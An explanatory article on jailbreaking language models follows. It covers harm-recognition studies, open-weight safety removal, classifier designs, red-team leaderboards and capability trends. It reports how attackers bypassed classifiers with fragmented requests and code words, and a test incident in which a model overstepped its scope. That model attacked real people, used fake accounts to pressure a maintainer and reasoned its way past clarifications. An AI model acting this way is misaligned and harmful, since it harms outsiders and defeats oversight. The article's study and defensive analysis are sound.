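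Commenters then argued over whether attackers must always win. One said that mathematicians had proved jailbreaks unfixable, but withdrew the strongest form of the claim after rereading the paper. Another pointed out that every password-protected system has an input that opens it, the password. Designers try to make such inputs too hard to find. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that attackers must win simply because jailbreaks exist, though many of the methods on the post's list took little effort.

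A second reply argued that a language model can produce many characters, and that the helpful, harmless assistant is only the default. On this view, some jailbreaks replace the assistant with another character, and asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author answered that users need the whole system to be safe, and that alignment by default requires that it be easy both to train a good persona and to keep that persona in charge. The author considered jailbreaks strong evidence against the second part, and the commenter agreed. The author claimed only weak evidence against the first part, from jailbreaks that seem to work without changing the persona.

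According to the third reply, the assistant means well but is gullible. Some jailbreaks tell a story that, if true, would justify answering. A model that believes the story makes a reasonable moral decision based on false information. One commenter compared this with *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him the battle is a simulation. Another objected that jailbroken models usually have no such false belief. The two sides could not agree on how many jailbreaks rely on a persuasive story.

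In the role confusion experiments, a ridiculous excuse worked almost as well as a plausible one, though a gullible listener should find the plausible one more convincing. At least in those attacks, the content of the story did little to persuade the model. The model was mistaken about where the text came from, a kind of gullibility that has little to do with moral judgement. A commenter had also observed that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak tends to weaken it, and the drop from 61% to 10% confirms this for forged reasoning.

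### What the existence of jailbreaks can establish

A small calculation shows how little follows from the fact that jailbreaks exist. It compares three hypotheses. The model may not understand the rule, as Marcus suggests. It may understand the rule without that understanding controlling its behaviour, as the inner misalignment argument holds. Or it may follow the rule in normal use and have an ordinary adversarial weakness. The calculation gives each hypothesis an equal prior probability, then estimates how likely the public would be to have found jailbreaks by now if that hypothesis were true.

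The numbers below are made up for illustration. The third likelihood is high because even a fairly well-behaved model would probably fail somewhere if thousands of people spent years attacking it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of jailbreaks if true | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grasp of the rule | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| A grasp that does not bind | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary adversarial weakness | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

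Under Bayes' theorem, each posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses. With equal priors, the first posterior is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.34, so the evidence has hardly changed the probabilities. Even if the third hypothesis had a likelihood of only 0.70, its posterior would still be 0.27.

Evidence helps separate the hypotheses when it is more likely under some than under others. Suppose a test shows that a model recognises a request as harmful while answering it. A reader might give that result a probability of 0.10 if the model has no grasp of the rule, 0.80 if it grasps the rule but is not bound by it, and 0.50 if it has an adversarial weakness. The posteriors would then be about 0.07, 0.58 and 0.34. These likelihoods are illustrative too, and a reader with a more demanding idea of "grasp" would choose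 others. Misbehaviour with no attacker present would also be informative, because a purely adversarial weakness should not produce it.

### Recognising harm while complying

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked inside models from three families for recognition that a request is harmful. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then averaged the model's internal states over each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction, *r*, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They repeated the procedure with both requests placed in a role-play scenario, which gave a second difference, *δ*.

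Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their measure is ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖². It is close to 1 if the original difference survives the role play at full strength, and close to 0 if little of it remains. In successful jailbreaks, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened where the model begins its answer. When the researchers altered the internal states to reverse selected effects of the role play, refusals returned. This suggests that the weakened signal helps cause the jailbreak.

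*HARC* (2026) found that harm recognition and refusal are partly separate inside two small models, and reported the same structure in five model families. These results are evidence against the idea that a jailbreak hides the harm from the model. They do not show that the model understands why the request is harmful, since a system can separate two classes of text using fairly superficial features.

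Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested recognition more directly and without using jailbreaks. They studied open-weight models that developers had given extra training in mathematics, coding or similar reasoning. The models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of plainly harmful requests before the extra training and between 60% and 95% after it. In many of these cases, the model's written reasoning included an excuse that the user had not given, such as that the user might be a security professional or a novelist.

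When the researchers asked the same models whether the requests were safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. So they could classify the requests correctly and still complied. Measurements inside one model suggest that the excuses contributed to its compliance, because its internal signal of harm weakened as the excuses accumulated, and artificially strengthening that signal brought refusals back.

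This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for models of the size tested (0.6 to 32 billion parameters). It gives less support to the more pessimistic forms of the second. Developers had disturbed the safety behaviour by accident, and Yong and Bach restored refusals to more than 95% in one model by adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to its training. However, they tested ordinary harmful requests rather than a determined attack.

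### Mythos 5 and misbehaviour without an attacker

In July 2026, a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, misbehaved during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies's team works. Anthropic had released the model the month before. The institute was measuring how well several models could attack a simulated computer network, and it asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

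According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) described the most serious case in October. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

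Nobody had jailbroken the model or told it to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the test's design contributed. The testers had not specifically told the model to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. But the model also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, instead emphasized to Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the tests, which he said this incident had in common with others at AI companies.

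During the test, Mythos 5's reasoning described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The team added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

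After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. The team then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that an attack would cause real harm. This mismatch between answers and actions was less widespread when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

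Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that the model gave, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. For example, the model treated a maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was fictional. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training favoured reasoning that helps a model finish its task, but it could not check this without access to Anthropic's training data. Yong and Bach found a similar pattern of excuses in much smaller models.

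An adversarial weakness cannot explain this behaviour, since there was no adversary. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions also make it hard to argue that it could not tell what the rule required. The result favours the hypothesis that a model can understand a rule without being constrained by it, at least on long and difficult cybersecurity tasks. Marcus could still reply, as with ChatGPT's early transcripts, that the model only produces whatever suits the setting. The experiment does not refute him, but a model that failed to understand rules in this way would be no less dangerous than one that disobeyed them.

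The team also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. Some other models rarely or never tried to do this. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the team could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

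Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long tasks. That would be an example of the mismatched generalisation that *Jailbroken* described in 2023. Attackers in that paper had to search for a kind of request that safety training had missed, whereas AISI's testers may have reached one just by giving the model a hard task.

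## DeepSeek-R1 and open-weight models: can safety be built into a model?

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a small fraction of the usual training cost, by DeepSeek's account. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, run it and modify it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model can leave out these safeguards, and the only one included in the download is the model's training.

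### The tests of early 2025

Researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. Software detected refusals, and people checked the results. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, however many attempts it needed.

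R1 failed on all 50 requests in a test that cost less than $50 to run. According to Fortune (2025), its answers included misinformation and instructions for cybercrime. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives failure rates of 26% for o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Futurism reported a rate of 96% for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, only two requests fewer than R1.

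Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not show this, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways. Some commenters on Cisco's post thought DeepSeek had more likely made little effort on safety. Another objected to the word "jailbreak", saying an open model has "no jail to break".

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published better evidence for that last point a few days later. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 and three closed models that customers could fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At first, all four refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a benchmark of how specific and convincing harmful answers are. After the team removed the safeguards, all four scored above 80% and rarely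 refused.

Scores like these can be misleading. One altered version of R1 scored over 93%, but the team read its answers and found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. The team therefore based its conclusion on a different version, which typically gave detailed answers.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the safeguards of fine-tunable models are "illusory", and that developers should judge each such model as if it were its own "evil twin", equally capable but willing to help with anything. The closed models' developers could have blocked these particular attacks with a simple filter on outputs, but DeepSeek could not filter the outputs of R1 copies on other people's computers.

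This is weak evidence that models do not understand their instructions, because the altered models did what their new trainers wanted. Fine-tuning steered them very effectively, but it worked just as well for an outsider as for the developer.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that people were wrong to look for safety in the model itself. The essay compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Its first premise is that an answer's harm usually depends on context the model lacks.

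Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short email telling a colleague that a project is due today and that she needs to open the linked document. A manager might send this message, but so might a criminal whose link leads to a page that steals passwords. The chatbot writes the same text for both and is never shown the linked page.

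If 10,000 people make this request and ten of them are criminals (the numbers are invented), a chatbot that answers everyone helps ten criminals, and one that refuses everyone turns away 9,990 honest users. A more intelligent chatbot would do no better, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two groups. The recipient's email system is better placed because it can scan the attachment and check the link against a list of known malicious sites. The criminals don't need a jailbreak, so fixing every jailbreak would not stop them.

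The essay applies the same reasoning to disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. The essay cites research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. On biological weapons, it argues that the information is already on the internet and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. It adds that most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary biology questions.

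Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use what a model has produced. They admit that this burdens everyone else. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic video is genuine and have to find other ways to check it.

They also want policymakers to assess marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools, after allowing for existing defences. By that measure, they judged the risk from open models in 2024 to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for fake intimate images of real people. Closed models did have one advantage, because a company can later review an account's whole history, and hundreds of queries reveal much more about a user's intentions than one does.

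Narayanan and Kapoor's last recommendations are about red-teaming. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". In their view, red teams should find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that defenders have time to prepare. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

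On this view, a refusal is a guess about a stranger's purpose, based on very little information. A clever person in the chatbot's position would guess wrong too, so a jailbreak is not a sign of stupidity. It also doesn't show that a disaster is near, because the risk depends on whether the answer adds anything to what the attacker already had and whether other defences hold. Narayanan and Kapoor thought jailbreaks were "potentially fixable" and considered the missing context a deeper problem.

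The essay is about misuse, and it partly acknowledges this limit by noting that its argument applies less strongly to other kinds of failure. The argument cannot explain why Mythos 5 continued its attack in the UK AI Security Institute's replays after the testers had supplied the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed such incidents at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), which they presented as a middle ground between the security and safety communities.

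### O'Keefe's reply, tested on two requests

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, accepted several of the essay's points but rejected its general claim. He wrote that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful.

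The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already exempted sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and had said that training models to refuse is not useless. They had also exempted intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images. So refusing everyone can be the right policy even where context matters, if honest users lose little.

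A simple calculation clarifies the disagreement. Let *p* be the share of people making a request who intend harm, *H* the extra harm each of them does with an answer, and *B* the benefit of an answer to each of the others. Refusing is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. The table uses made-up numbers to compare the phishing email with a request for complete instructions for a weapon of mass destruction.

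| Request | *p* | *H* | *B* | *p* × *H* | (1 − *p*) × *B* | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email about a deadline | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | about 1 | Answer |
| Weapon instructions, hard to find elsewhere | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | about 10 | Refuse |
| Weapon instructions, easy to find elsewhere | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | about 10 | Answer |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the email, and O'Keefe's position fits the second row. The third row shows that the case for refusing depends heavily on marginal risk. A developer who isn't sure whether the second or third row is correct has good reason to refuse, since refusing wrongly does little harm compared with the harm that answering wrongly could do.

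Even if a model refuses weapon requests, a patient attacker can ask it a series of ordinary biology questions, each of which looks more like the email request than the weapon request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who the user is, for instance through an employer or university, to supply the missing context. That could help a company that controls access to its model, but nobody can check the identity of a person running a downloaded copy.

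The calculation also assumes that a refusal stops the people who intend harm. If it stops only a fraction of them, the left-hand side must be multiplied by that fraction. If it stops one in 200, the 1,000 in the second row falls to 5, and refusing is no longer worthwhile. Open-weight models may be close to this situation, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Safety training can then do little, so the developer's main choices are what to teach the model and whether to release it.

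### Building safety in more deeply

Some researchers think developers add safety too late. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training to the security of the internet, which was designed without attackers in mind and has had protection added ever since. The paper, which Bengio co-wrote, predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for security from the start, because new jailbreaks take far less effort than new defences. LeCun similarly calls for safety to be designed in, but for a different kind of AI system.

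Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden ability for an attacker to recover. They can also try to make models resist later tampering. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every tampering attack.

*Position* (2026) argues for combining controls on the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each fails in a different way. It concedes that much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. A model that has never learned any virology, for example, can help neither a terrorist nor a vaccine researcher with it. The paper also concedes that a model may work out a forbidden answer by combining permitted facts.

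### How much the answer adds

In 2024, the evidence on marginal risk favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported that a review by a large group of researchers had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or other tools did. A widely discussed MIT study had warned that models could reveal how to make biological weapons, but it had not compared them with a web search. AI as Normal Technology's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reported that RAND and OpenAI had made this comparison and found that people using a language model did not do significantly better than people using only the internet.

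These results describe the models of that time and cover only the search for information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticised OpenAI's study for not examining whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory and materials. Murphy and colleagues were more worried, but in February 2025 they still called the evidence of harm "mixed" because people could cause the same kinds of harm without AI.

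The added risk of a release also depends on the baseline. A new open-weight model usually adds little risk compared with one released a month earlier, but it may add a great deal compared with the tools people had in 2023. If regulators compare each model only with the one before it, every release could pass while the total risk keeps rising.

### Should developers release the weights?

Many safety researchers conclude from such findings that nobody can control a model after its release. Murphy and colleagues stress that released weights cannot be recalled, and call for society to decide what level of risk is acceptable before models exceed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI as arguing that the extreme risks of releasing some future models may outweigh the benefits.

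Opponents call such limits futile, self-serving or both. If attackers can misuse any model without a jailbreak, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, keeping the weights secret prevents only some of the harm. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) accepts that attackers can remove an open model's safety training, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of FAR.AI's. He argues that restricting the best closed models mainly hinders defenders, because attackers already have capable models that nobody monitors. He also wants American laboratories to release more open-weight models.

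The charge of self-interest is old, and people can make it without having a low opinion of the technology. In a passage that CSET quotes, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of persuading policymakers that AI is dangerous enough to need licences. LeCun has made a similar accusation. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, did the same in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

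The accusation is plausible, since closed laboratories would gain from limits on their cheaper rivals. But FAR.AI sells no competing model, and its measurements would be just as accurate if it did. Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

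Anthropic did not sign the letter, and in a statement it published, Amodei denied ever having supported a ban. He said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years.

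Not everyone who fears superintelligence wants to restrict open weights, either. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, and that only the leading laboratories are close to building it. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

### Open-weight models in 2026

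By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and they were only months behind the best closed models. They could still be easy to jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but its safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

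Z.ai, another Chinese company, was more cautious with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It held back the weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But critics told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that such protections are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

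Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models add little risk in cybersecurity. By their own method, that judgement therefore needs revisiting.

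Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because the company's questions triggered the closed models' security filters. The filters could not distinguish a victim's questions from an attacker's, the same problem as with the phishing email.

Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, has changed his emphasis as evidence has accumulated. In April he criticised "open-weight fearmongering", although he thought the cybersecurity worry was more serious than earlier ones. Blanco reports that in early October Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Later that month, there was a flood of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black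 October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the risks of AI in cybersecurity had started to materialise. It is harder to say how much open weights contributed, because closed models also find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues counted more than 10,000 that defenders had found using Claude Mythos Preview.

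## Tests of how long safeguards hold, 2025 to 2026

Filters and monitors on a closed model can be worth having even if someone eventually gets past them, because a safeguard that takes an expert a day to break will stop many people who would get past one that takes ten minutes. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how much effort a successful attack takes.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

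In his December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team at the UK AI Security Institute broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, gives the same figures and adds that both attacks were universal jailbreaks for questions about biological misuse and worked about equally well. The newer model took roughly 40 times as much expert effort because the team had to invent a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

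The institute says its team has found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and that the jailbroken systems answer nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

Seven hours is far from typical, though. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended kinds of harm. On another model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

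Davies thinks this unevenness explains why jailbreaking is hard for outsiders to follow. A company reports that its new model is robust, and somebody quickly posts a toxic answer from it on social media. The report and the post can both be accurate, because the company may have protected the model against only a narrow set of requests.

He also called time "a pretty rough metric". The time an attack takes depends on what the attackers already know and what tools they have built. His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, so the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours may understate how much the defences improved. Criminals can gain experience too, and a defence that takes an expert seven hours to break today may take less time later.

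### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Davies credited the gains to companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers. Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explained in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how attackers got around that design and what Anthropic changed.

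Some attackers broke a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through harmless material, so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to answer in code words or metaphors, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that someone could find an attack that lowered performance even less.

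Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. A code word is easier to detect when the classifier also has the instruction that introduced it. The new classifier worked better but cost about 50% more to run, so the company looked for ways to make it cheaper.

The final system has two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal state, checks every exchange. The probe costs almost nothing because the chatbot has to compute that state anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

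final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination catches more attacks than either part alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack four versions of the system by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

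| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Running cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

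The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk flaw, and nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Four attacks had done so on the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the final system in the background on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system would have refused 0.05% of them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. But their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

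The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weaker than the table suggests, because it depends on a single flaw. If the system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws on average. Assuming independent attempts, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence too. The paid red-teamers also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the bounty programme found at least one, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

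### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Companies usually test their own safeguards differently, which makes the safeguards hard to compare. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, began with 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the team tried 1,500 combinations. A program chose 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

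The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the more successful ones on 24 others. It dropped any combination that succeeded on fewer than half of the requests at either stage and ran the rest on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one or more domains.

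| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the red-teamer's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model. The random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made the attacks more effective against the same weaknesses but had not revealed different ones.

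The $14,000 figure is a minimum. Even if none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker who kept paying might eventually find one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". But the announcement overstates one result, saying that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the red-teamer's combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

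Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies, such as one that Davies and his co-authors published in 2026. Such methods cost more but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The team also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. Software judged the answers. Compared with human judgements, it missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

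Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. This is a reasonable objection to ranking models by the number of jailbreaks, but it is less persuasive when applied to the requests, which FAR.AI had chosen because they involved serious harm.

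In 2025, FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped the companies reduce the risks, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). A year later, FAR.AI failed to break the models' successors with fixed attacks. This is consistent with real improvement, but the later test was not a repeat of the earlier one.

### Do more capable models resist better?

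When Davies started working on jailbreaks, some people expected that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. The institute examined this using data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. It plotted each model's GPQA score against its average resistance to a selection of the competitors' attacks and found an R² of 0.097.

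R² measures how much better one can predict one quantity by knowing another. Without any information about a model, the best guess for how well it resists attack is the average across all the models. The best-fitting straight line through the plot instead predicts each model's resistance from its capability. An R² of 0.097 means that the sum of the squared errors is about 10% smaller with the line than with the average. If the line predicted resistance perfectly, there would be no errors and R² would be 1.

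The correlation behind this figure is about 0.31, so more capable models did tend to resist slightly better, as Davies acknowledged, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort companies put into their defences. R² alone cannot show that, though the institute has also worked directly with the companies. It adds that capability can help an attacker, for instance when a chatbot can converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

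Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much closer relationship. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models and used these to attack 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human jailbreakers and made up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. When four early Llama models were excluded, the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it.

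To predict success, Panfilov and colleagues convert each test score *p*, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They subtract the target's log-odds from the attacker's to get the capability gap, *δ*. For a typical target, they estimate:

log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × *δ* − 0.79

They assume that a human attacker would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives a success rate of about 31% against a model with the same score (*δ* = 0), about 11% against one that scores 0.95, and about 2% against one that scores 0.98. They therefore predict that human red-teaming will become less effective as models surpass human ability.

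The prediction assumes that the attacker's ability stays fixed, but real attackers can learn, share a jailbreak that works, or get help from another AI system. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that better open-weight models will make existing systems easier to attack. The early Llama models were an exception to the prediction, as they resisted attacks much better than expected from their test scores. The researchers suspect that Meta's safety training was responsible. Llama 2 was so cautious that it sometimes refused harmless requests.

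The two studies may disagree partly because Panfilov's targets ranged from very small models to OpenAI's o3, and a trend is easier to detect over a wide range. Panfilov's strongest targets were also more capable than every attacker in that study, whereas the institute's attackers were human. FAR.AI's results fit the institute's conclusion better. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer than any model in Panfilov's study, yet one person combining known techniques found hundreds of ways to jailbreak them.

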